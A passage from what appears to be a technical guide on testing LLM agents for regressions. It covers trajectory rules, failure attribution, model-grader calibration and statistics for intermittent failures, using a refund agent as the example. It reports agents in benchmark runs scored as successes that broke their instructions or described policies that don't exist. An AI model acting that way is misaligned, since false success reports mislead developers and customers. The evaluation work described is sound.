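Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, report that 27% to 78% of the τ-bench runs scored as successes contained at least one violation. This range is less certain because GPT-5 judged the transcripts and was also one of the three agents under test. It counts false statements, such as describing a policy that doesn't exist, as well as forbidden actions. The researchers read 131 cases by hand and found that some successes were accidental, caused by quirks of the simulated customer.

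### Rules over the whole trajectory

Developers can catch unsafe routes without prescribing a single correct one by writing rules that every trajectory has to satisfy. "Never delete a file before backing it up" becomes:

for every step t at which the agent deletes file f, there is an earlier step s < t at which a backup of f succeeded

*AgentLTL* (2026) writes rules for an agent's behavior in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, so that a program can check them. For the refund agent, one rule could forbid any refund before an order lookup, and another could forbid refunding more than the price of the returned items. The agent could do anything else in any order.

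The developers have to choose rules that matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs that had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench and found 723 violations of the agents' instructions. In 449 of these, Claude wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In another 11, an agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. Neither habit necessarily harms a customer. Breaking a rule should fail a test only if it would be a problem even when the result is right. The developers can count the other violations without failing the test.

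### Milestones and partial credit

Milestones are intermediate goals within a task. For example, in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a language model labels each step of a computer-use trajectory with the subgoal it serves, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it or completed it.

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see progress on tasks the agent can't finish yet.

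Partial credit can hide the fault that a regression test is meant to catch. Suppose the refund test gave a quarter of the marks each for looking up the order, issuing only one refund, paying the right amount and telling the customer. The run that refunded $85 would score 75% despite paying the wrong amount. The developers can record milestones to see where runs go wrong, but the check on the amount should determine whether the trial passes.

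### Prefixes written by an older model

When developers give a new model an old model's trajectory, the new model receives the old model's messages as if it had written them itself. It may continue in the old model's style or face a situation it would have avoided. When Gonuguntla switched models partway through a run, the next command usually changed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. This raised the rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. A new model might therefore go along with an old model's mistake because it appears to be the new model's own.

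The refund prefix is fairly safe because it contains only one tool call and its result. A prefix with 40 steps of another model's reasoning is riskier. After changing models, the developers can run the new model from the start several times and take new prefixes from the runs that reach the same decision. If hardly any runs reach it, the step-level test no longer reflects how the agent works, and they should retire it.

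### Structural tests and the test pyramid

In ordinary software, the test pyramid is a guideline for how many tests of each kind to write. A team should have many cheap tests of small parts, fewer tests of how the parts work together, and fewer still of the entire system. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, adapted this to agents at BMW and Amazon Web Services. Their example is an agent that searches for events in Munich:

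1. Component tests check each part alone, such as whether the event search tool returns the expected results.
2. Interaction tests replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared responses, and check that the agent calls the search tool with the right city and date.
3. Acceptance tests run the full agent with the real model.

Each layer runs only if the one below it passes, so a broken tool doesn't lead to many expensive model calls. The tests record a trace of every turn, including model calls, tool calls and memory access. Assertions, statements that must be true for the test to pass, then compare the trace with the expected behaviour.

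One case study is a prototype agent that helps drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the trace must contain one call that looks up the customer and another that saves the number. The developers can translate the customer's message and reuse the rest of the test, because it doesn't check the wording of the reply. In another test, prepared responses take the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle check. The real model then handles a request for winter tyres next Monday, and the test checks that it books the right appointment. The second test is close to a step-level test, with a prefix the developers wrote themselves.

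The second agent helps engineers diagnose faults in cloud services. The developers have its tools return signs of an invented fault, such as a missing network access rule, and check whether the agent identifies it. They also require the agent to look at the system's architecture before its logs, because different services produce similar error messages. Anthropic warns about requiring this kind of fixed order. An agent that found the right cause from the logs alone would fail, so it is better to pass or fail the agent on its diagnosis.

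Kohl and colleagues report faster debugging and reusable tests, but they didn't count the faults that the tests caught or compare them with another approach. Their tests covered 96% of the driver agent's code, but coverage measures how much of the code ran, not how many of the model's possible decisions the tests tried. The refund agent's code could have full coverage and still allow an $85 refund, because a mocked model never chooses the wrong amount.

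### Finding the step worth testing

To write a step-level test, the developers first have to find the step that went wrong. This is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the failed run, τ^(t) the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z equal 1 for failure and 0 for success. The decisive step is then:

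t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures of multi-agent systems this way, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the mistakes in the transcripts. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the responsible agent but only 14.2% for the exact step. The predictions were more useful when counted across many failures. On the hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

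Newer models are much better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on failures from the same dataset. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29.

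Real trajectories can be much longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small model, found the exact step 7.6% of the time when it read the whole log at once. This rose to 24.1% with a method that picks out suspicious steps, then checks whether each error came from an earlier instruction.

People also disagree about which step is the right place to intervene. When two of the study's annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. A model whose choice doesn't match the label may still have picked a reasonable step.

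Some disagreement comes from different definitions of a cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the second agent is the cause under this definition, while the first is the cause under the earliest-mistake definition. A team might want a test for each agent's mistake.

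Better records also help. When Chen and colleagues included each step's inputs and details of the system, as well as the agents' outputs, step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%. Letting the diagnosing agent rerun parts of the failed run raised it to 33%. With very long logs, the model may stop searching too soon. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), where the median log length was 286,000 tokens, prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed causes and false ones, from 0.471 to 0.608.

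Many failures don't have a single bad step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures on τ-bench tasks, looking for an action that made the correct result impossible. They found one in only 66 cases (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before it finished. Such failures are conventionally labeled at the step where the agent stopped, so a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. An end-to-end test suits these failures better than a single-step test.

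### Checking the suspected step by replay

Developers can test a suspected step by changing it and running the agent forward. Shah keeps the steps before it fixed, has the model make that decision again, and repeats this many times. For one of the bad refunds, the results should look roughly like this:

| Decision the model makes again | Wrong refunds afterwards |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | About 15% |
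| Choosing the refund amount | About 15% |
| Writing the final message | 100% |

Redrawing either of the first two decisions usually makes the run succeed, but redrawing the last one can't, because the agent has already paid. Shah's rule picks the latest step where redrawing still makes a clear difference, which here is the choice of amount. So far, Shah has validated the method only on small synthetic models with known causes.

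Redrawing is less useful when the agent makes the same mistake every time, but developers can instead replace the action with a better one. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. This test is too lenient for an intermittent failure, because the refund agent would probably succeed after any harmless change.

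Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by comparing each correction with a placebo that replays the original action. They gave 13 recent models 62 failed runs and asked each model to choose one step and propose a replacement action. Corrections from Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between the models were too small to establish a ranking.

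Small differences in a diagnosis can affect whether a correction helps. In one of the failed runs, nine models rewrote the agent's e-mail to the customer. The agent then succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the success rate fell from three in five to zero. Developers should check that correcting a suggested step helps before building a test around it.

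### How far to trust a model grader

A program can check the amount of a refund, but developers need a person or a language model to judge whether the agent explained it clearly. Code is usually more accurate when it can perform the check. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model grader agreed on 95. The model often had to judge from what was visible on the screen, where a nearly correct result can look finished.

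A model grader also needs the right evidence. Naagarajan and Streif used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge customer-service runs from their transcripts. It labeled 99% of them failures, and its confidence scores were no better than chance at separating good runs from bad. Success depended on the final state of the database, and good and bad runs could end with the same polite message.

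People don't always agree with each other either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on phone tasks 88.4% of the time. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), model graders agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its result. These disagreements are another reason to write trajectory rules in code where possible.

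The percentage of matching verdicts can make a grader look better than it is, especially when most runs get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a run. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. AgentLTL compared a coded rule with a model grader, both of which checked whether an agent's answer was based on its tool results. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the rule passed 20.9% of the runs and the model passed 6.4%, so chance alone would give:

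p_e = 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 0.754

Kappa is therefore only 0.09. By contrast, the model grader in *D3-Gym* (2026) agreed with a person on 48 of 52 outputs, with a kappa of 0.85. In all four disagreements, the grader rejected work the person had accepted.

Regression suites are especially prone to this problem because nearly every run should pass. If 98% of runs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

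To calibrate a model grader, developers have people grade a sample of runs, then revise the grader's instructions until its verdicts closely match theirs. The sample needs plenty of failures, including the original incident. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts graded 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts. They worked from the same instructions, completion criteria and database changes as the model, so differences in information couldn't explain any disagreements. Anthropic also recommends writing a clear rubric, using a separate grader for each quality and letting graders answer "Unknown".

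The developers should then check the grader on new runs and count false passes and false failures separately, because a false pass can hide a bug that has returned, while a false failure wastes someone's time. They can use the two error rates to correct the measured pass rate. If they change the grader's model, they need to recalibrate the grader.

### Choosing a level

Unless the fault is in ordinary code, developers should start with an end-to-end test, because it checks what the customer gets and survives most changes to the agent. They can then adapt it or add narrower tests according to the type of failure:

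| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The result is wrong, such as an $85 refund | End-to-end, with code that checks the outcome |
| One known decision causes the failure | Add a step-level test for quick checks during the repair |
| An action is unacceptable even if the result is right, such as sharing records without consent | Add a trajectory rule |
| The agent gives up or leaves out part of the task | End-to-end, with milestones that show where it stopped |
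| A tool or the scaffold has a bug | A component test, or an interaction test with a mocked model |
| The agent's explanation or tone is poor | End-to-end, with a calibrated model grader |

For the scarf refund, the developers could run the step-level test after every prompt edit and the end-to-end test before each release. If the step-level test passes but the end-to-end test fails, they shouldn't release the new version. The agent may be making a second mistake elsewhere, or the prefix may be out of date.

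## Deciding whether an intermittent failure is fixed

The shop's developers rewrite the part of the prompt about partial returns and rerun the refund test. The old version paid the wrong amount in 3 of 20 trials, and the new version gets all 20 right. An edit that did nothing could easily produce these results, so the developers need to work out how strong the evidence is and how many more trials to run.

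### Comparing three failures with none

Fisher's exact test compares two small sets of results. It starts by supposing that the edit had no effect. In that case, the 40 trials came from equally reliable agents, 3 of them happened to fail, and those 3 could have fallen anywhere among the 40. The probability that all 3 fell among the old version's trials is:

p = C(20, 3) / C(40, 3) = 1,140 / 9,880 ≈ 0.115

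This is a one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the new version if the edit did nothing. Researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference real. With no failures after the edit, p would have been below 0.05 only if the old version had failed at least 5 times in 20 (p ≈ 0.024). More trials would also help. If the old version failed 6 times in 40 and the new one never failed in 40, p would be about 0.013.

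Fisher's test allows for uncertainty in the old failure rate. A simpler calculation assumes that the rate is exactly 15%, so the chance of 20 clean runs without a fix is 0.85^20, or about 4%. This can overstate the evidence for a fix, because 3 failures in 20 runs would also fit a true rate of 5%. At that rate, an unchanged agent would produce 20 clean runs 36% of the time.

### How often the new version might still fail

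If an agent fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean runs, the bound is 13.9%. The new version could still pay the wrong amount in about one run in seven.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. This gives 15% for 20 clean runs and 1% for 300. Ruling out a failure rate takes the same number of clean runs as the number of runs a developer would need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate.

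*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, requires 29 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A team that plans to allow one failure needs 473 runs to rule out a rate of 1%.

Whether 20 clean runs are enough depends on the failure rate the team can accept. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) had the same result in a different setting, with no false detections in 20 components. The study reported this as a success because the upper bound of 13.9% was below the 20% tolerance it had set in advance. The shop would be unlikely to accept wrong refunds in 20% of partial returns.

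### How many trials a comparison needs

Developers can estimate the number of trials before they run any. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of the old and new versions, d the difference between them, and n the number of trials of each version. The variance of one pass-or-fail trial is p(1 − p). Averaging n trials divides it by n, and comparing two versions adds their variances. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is therefore:

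SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

To keep false alarms to 5%, the developers call a difference real only if it is larger than 1.645 standard errors. To detect a real difference 90% of the time, they need d to be a further 1.282 standard errors above that line. Setting d equal to the sum and solving for n gives:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The same formula works with pass rates. If the edit cut wrong refunds from 15% to 2%, the developers would need about 75 trials of each version to detect the change. This number is approximate because the formula is less accurate when failures are rare, and Fisher's test would need somewhat more trials. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% takes about 215 trials per version, and detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 745.

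Small differences take many runs to detect because n depends on the square of d. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared agents on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. To detect a 2-point improvement 80% of the time, a team needs about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs, or 8 if the agent's score varies as little as that of the steadiest agent in their study.

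### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A team that fixes the number of trials in advance may run many more than it needs. Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough. The developers choose two failure rates to tell apart, such as 15% for "not fixed" and 2% for "fixed". They start with a ratio of 1 and multiply it after each trial:

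- by 0.98 / 0.85 ≈ 1.153 after a clean run
- by 0.02 / 0.15 ≈ 0.133 after a failure

With a 5% chance of error each way, the developers call the failure fixed when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and not fixed when it falls to 1/19. If every run is clean, this takes 21 runs, because each clean run multiplies the ratio by 1.153 and 1.153^21 is just over 19. A single failure cancels about 14 clean runs, so the developers would then need 35 clean runs. If two of the first nine runs fail, they can stop testing and return to the prompt.

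On average, the test needs roughly 27 runs if the true failure rate is 2% and 15 if it is still 15%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes 40 runs and allows up to two failures.

The test only compares a failure rate of 2% with one of 15%. An edit that cut the rate to 7%, about half the old rate, would still have a 22% chance of producing 21 clean runs in a row. The test also treats the old rate as known, but the shop estimated it from only 20 trials.

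Developers can't get the same savings by checking an ordinary p-value after every run and stopping when it drops below 0.05, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a false result. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer labelled examples, warns that ordinary confidence intervals can become invalid for this reason. It uses e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if there is no real effect. Wald's ratio has this property too. If the shop waited for a ratio of 20 instead of 19, it would need 22 clean runs, and it could check after every one.

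### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Bhardwaj judges a test by comparing the required pass rate with a confidence interval, the range of true pass rates that fit the results reasonably well. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise.

The usual textbook interval is a poor choice here, because it shrinks to a single point when every trial passes. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval instead. With p̂ as the observed pass rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

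[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When all n trials pass, the lower end simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). For 20 clean runs it is 84%, so the refund test would be inconclusive if the requirement were 95%. The shop would need 73 clean runs to pass. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent must meet an 85% requirement and passes 90% of its trials. The result is inconclusive after 50 and 100 trials, and becomes a pass after 200.

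Bhardwaj's second rule for comparing versions reports a regression if the p-value is below 0.05 and the observed drop is at least δ, the smallest drop that matters. If the p-value is higher, the test passes only if there were enough trials to detect such a drop reliably. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The shop's results would be inconclusive under a version of this rule for detecting improvements.

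Because the rule requires an observed drop of at least δ, it misses about half of the regressions whose true size is δ, however many trials the team runs. If δ is 10 points and the pass rate really falls by 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller than 10 points about half the time. Bhardwaj's stated detection rate of 90% is therefore wrong for a drop of exactly δ. A team can avoid this by setting δ well below the drop it wants to catch.

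### A Bayesian alternative

A p-value doesn't give the probability that the edit worked. Bayesian analysis does, but the developers first have to state what they believed before the test. If they start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after f failures in n trials their beliefs about the rate follow a Beta distribution:

failure rate ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

This gives Beta(4, 18) for the old version and Beta(1, 21) for the new one. The edit probably helped, because there is a 94.7% probability that the new version fails less often than the old one. It may not have helped enough, because the probability that the new version's failure rate is below 2% is only 35%.

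These figures depend heavily on the starting beliefs. The calculation treats the two rates as unrelated, although many prompt edits change nothing. Suppose the developers instead start with a 50% chance that the edit had no effect, and treat the rates as unrelated only if it had one. After the same 40 trials, the chance that the edit had no effect is 55%, so three failures against none are too few to settle the question for them.

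Bhardwaj also offers Bayesian verdicts. With the error rates used in the report, a test fails if the probability of a drop larger than δ is above 95%, and passes if it is below 10%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that Bayesian conclusions stay valid whatever stopping rule the team uses, because they depend only on the starting beliefs and the data. This assumes the team runs the test cases in random order and the model doesn't change partway through. Even when the conclusions are valid in this sense, that doesn't limit how often a team will wrongly announce a fix if it tries many useless edits and keeps testing each one until the probability looks high.

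### False alarms across a suite

Many teams prefer a simple rule, such as requiring 8 passes in 10 trials. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, suggests 10 to 50 runs, with a threshold of 0.8 for a task that the agent should pass 90% of the time. With 10 runs, the chance that a healthy 90% agent gets 7 passes or fewer is:

1 − (0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349) ≈ 0.070

The three numbers in brackets are the probabilities of exactly 8, 9 and 10 passes. A 7% false alarm rate may be acceptable for one test. But if a suite has 50 such tests, the chance that at least one fails by luck is 1 − 0.93^50, or about 97%. The team would see three or four false alarms per run on average, and would soon learn to ignore them.

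The rule also often misses real regressions. An agent whose pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80% still passes at least 8 of 10 runs about 68% of the time.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm correction to control false alarms. The team sorts the p-values of its m tests from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With 50 tests, the smallest p-value must be 0.001 or less to count as significant. For a task with a known pass rate of 90%, this would take at least 6 failures in 10 trials, so a test that short would catch only a severe drop in the pass rate.

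The team could instead rerun each failed test with 10 fresh trials and raise an alarm only if it fails again. This cuts the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the suite from 97% to about 22%. However, an agent whose success rate on one task has fallen to 80% would fail both rounds only about 10% of the time. Reducing both false alarms and missed regressions requires more trials.

### Comparing versions on the same cases

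A team that runs two versions on the same suite can compare them case by case. McNemar's test uses only the cases where one version passes and the other fails. If neither version is better overall, each is equally likely to be the one that passes in such a case.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases. Both methods succeed on 7 and both fail on 4. The new method fixes 8 cases that the old one got wrong and breaks 1 that it got right. The chance that nine coin tosses split at least this unevenly, in either direction, is:

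p = 2 × [C(9, 0) + C(9, 1)] / 2^9 = 20 / 512 ≈ 0.039

A two-sided Fisher test that ignores the pairing compares 15 successes in 20 with 8 in 20 and gives a p-value of about 0.054. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both versions run on the same cases, and much of the variation in scores comes from differences in difficulty between cases.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculated how much this can help. They wanted to test whether a change that made a model cheaper to run had also made it less accurate. If two equally good versions disagree on a share f of N cases, the variance of the difference between their scores is f/N. For two versions that each score 50% and disagree on 10% of cases, this is one fifth of the variance calculated by treating the scores as independent, so the standard error is smaller by a factor of about 2.2.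 With enough cases, the researchers could attribute an accuracy drop of only 0.3% to a real decline in the model.

They also recommend removing cases where versions rarely disagree, because these cost money and add nothing to this comparison. They cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative cases. A team should be more careful about removing cases from a regression suite, because a case based on a serious incident may pass for months and still be needed to catch the failure if it returns.

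The refund test passes 85% of the time, so two runs of the same agent will give different results on it 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). A changed result on one case is therefore weak evidence about that case, even if the suite as a whole shows a clear difference. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't measure how much the results would change if the team ran everything again.

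If a team has several trials of each case, it can calculate each case's pass rate under both versions and test the differences. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) lists the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired scores like these, which accounts for the size of each difference as well as its direction. The team should also check whether one case produces most of the overall gain. Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a group of tasks but by 0.300 on a single task, and nobody had repeated the runs.

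### Whole runs or single steps

Suppose an agent performs a task in 50 steps and has to get every step right. After an update, its success rate on each step slips from 99% to 98%. If the steps are independent, its success rate on the whole task falls from 0.99^50, or 60.5%, to 0.98^50, or 36.4%. The sample-size formula shows how many trials the team needs to detect this, with 5% false alarms and 90% power (the chance of detecting a real change):

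| Test | Change in pass rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 99% to 98% | About 2,500 |
| Whole run | 60.5% to 36.4% | About 70 |

Whole runs need far fewer trials because the small losses add up over many steps, but they don't necessarily need fewer model calls. Seventy runs of 50 steps can use up to 3,500 calls, compared with 2,500 for the single-step tests.

The advantage disappears if only one step gets worse. The whole-task success rate then falls from 60.5% to 59.9%, and the team would need about 110,000 whole runs per version to detect the change. A single-step test would still need about 2,500 trials, if the team tested the right step. Whole runs are better for detecting a slight decline across all steps, such as after a model update, while single-step tests are better for a known weak point.

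### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume that one trial doesn't affect another. If leftover files or cached responses make 20 trials behave like about four independent ones, 20 clean runs put an upper bound of about 50% on the failure rate instead of 14%. Bhardwaj warns that some providers cache responses to identical requests and that a model may change during a test. Mixing trials of the old and new versions in random order keeps such changes from affecting only one version.

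Trials can also share something about the case itself. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates two sources of variation: some tasks are harder than others, and an agent behaves inconsistently on the same task. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

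Repeating the same task reduces only the uncertainty caused by the agent's inconsistency. The shop can rerun this conversation to check whether it now works, but to find out whether partial returns work in general, it will usually learn more from running 20 different conversations once each than from running one conversation 20 times.

### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

The refund grader reads payment records, so it should rarely be wrong. A model that judges whether the agent explained the refund clearly will make more mistakes, and these distort the measured pass rate. Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the share of good runs that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of bad runs that it fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the observed pass rate, which combines correct passes with bad runs that slip through:

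p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, a grader might pass 98% of good runs and fail 90% of bad ones. If it passes 94% of an agent's runs, the corrected pass rate is (0.94 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.88, or 95.5%.

Grader errors also make comparisons harder, because the measured difference equals the real difference multiplied by the denominator. With this grader, a real improvement from 85% to 100% would appear as a rise from 84.8% to 98%, or 13.2 points instead of 15. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, because small errors in q₀ and q₁ then have a large effect.

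Teams estimate q₀ and q₁ by comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones on a calibration set, and those estimates are uncertain too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. The corrected share of similar pairs was therefore:

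(observed share − 0.032) / 0.840

If the observed share is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero. After a successful fix, if the agent fails 1% of the time and the grader wrongly fails 3% of good runs, most of the reported failures will be false. Three false alarms in 94 are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% to 9%. The correction therefore can't show whether any failures remain, and a person would have to read the flagged runs to find out.

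*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for choosing which examples people should label to narrow that interval. The correction assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both versions of the agent. That may be false if the new version fails in a new way, so the team should label some of the new version's runs too.

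Asking the same grader repeatedly doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this for 21 combinations of models and prompts on one benchmark. Ten ratings from the same model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### Choosing a case because it failed

Teams usually write a test because a run failed, which makes the failure look more common than it is. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran 150 tasks eight times each. The agent succeeded in all eight runs on 77 tasks and in none on 28. If an agent nearly always passes a task, the run after a failure will probably succeed whether or not the developers have fixed anything.

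The shop should therefore leave the original customer's run out of its count of 3 in 20. It should also take into account how it picked the case. Suppose the developers tried 20 different requests, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and ran each one 20 times. There is a 79% chance that at least one request would fail three or more times. If they built their test from that request, its apparent failure rate would be at least 15%, but an unchanged agent would still pass all of the next 20 runs 36% of the time.

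The remedy is to choose the case first, then rerun the old version and use only the new results as the baseline. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) used this kind of comparison. It gave some coding agents a record of their failed attempt and had others try again without one, to measure how many bugs a plain retry would fix.

Choosing the best of several edits causes the same bias. If the failure rate is 15% and the developers try five useless edits with 20 runs each, at least one edit has an 18% chance of passing all 20 runs. They should test the winner again with fresh trials and ignore the results they used to choose it.

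### How strong AgentAssay's results are

In a single-author technical report, Bhardwaj describes testing AgentAssay with 7,605 trials on five models, at a total cost of $227. He claims that sequential testing cuts the number of trials by 78%, and that comparing "behavioural fingerprints" detects changes that don't show up in pass rates. A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers describing features of a trajectory, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was.

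| Method | Average trials | Average cost | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system, using existing recordings | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The detection rates don't show that any method can find a regression. Bhardwaj didn't introduce any faults, and the agents passed every trial, so the first two methods had no drop in the pass rate to detect. The fingerprints varied, but without a known change, the 86% could be real detections or false alarms. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

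The saving of 78% has a similar weakness. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials every time because every trial passed. If an agent sometimes failed, the number of trials would vary and often be higher. The full system needed no trials because it analysed existing recordings, but a new version has no recordings. Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the report that a new version always needs fresh runs.

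The report also underestimates how many trials a comparison needs. It estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials, or 109 in an example with a 90% pass rate. Bhardwaj's formula for comparing two versions gives about 215 trials of each for a drop from 90% to 80%, and the formula for a single version gives about 190. About 100 would be right for comparing one version with a fixed standard of 90%, where only the new version's results are uncertain.

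The sequential example has a similar mistake. It gives an average of 34 trials for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but the report's formula gives about 54.

These differences affect the budget. At $5 to $15 per run of a complex agent, Bhardwaj estimates that 50 tests with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. With 215 trials each, testing the new version alone would cost about $54,000 to $161,000, and running the old version alongside it would double that. Bhardwaj's experiments cost about 3 cents per trial, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to test agents that work for a long time. The three verdicts and the sequential test are still useful because they rest on established statistics rather than on these experiments.

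### Matching the tolerance to the harm

The acceptable failure rate should depend on the consequences of a failure. If the shop handles 1,000 partial returns a month and each mistake costs it $60, a 1% failure rate costs $600 a month. A rate of 13.9%, the upper limit after 20 clean runs, would cost about $8,300. The shop can compare these amounts with the cost of 299 test runs. If the failure is only a clumsy sentence in a reply, accepting a rate of up to 10% and requiring 29 clean runs might be enough.

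This reasoning suits losses that a company can measure and repay. *R-BED* argues that a low expected cost never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* allows a threshold such as 95% for ordinary rules but keeps safety thresholds absolute. Roitman suggests a threshold of 1.0 for safety-critical tasks.

Even if every trial passes, a small number of trials is weak evidence that a failure is fixed. Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how quickly clean results become weaker evidence as failures become rarer. 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. But 520 clean trials barely help to distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%, because both rates would usually produce few failures or none. One reproduced failure, however,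 is enough to show that the agent can do the harmful thing.

If a failure must happen less than once in 100,000 runs, a team would need about 300,000 clean trials to confirm a fix, which is rarely practical. The team should instead prevent the action in ordinary code, for example with a refund tool that rejects any amount above the price of the returned items.

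## What research on software regression testing offers

Software engineers have long dealt with tests that fail at random, suites that take too long to run and fixes that don't work. Much of what they have learned applies to agents, but some of their usual remedies would hide faults like the $85 refund.

### How common flaky tests are, and what causes them

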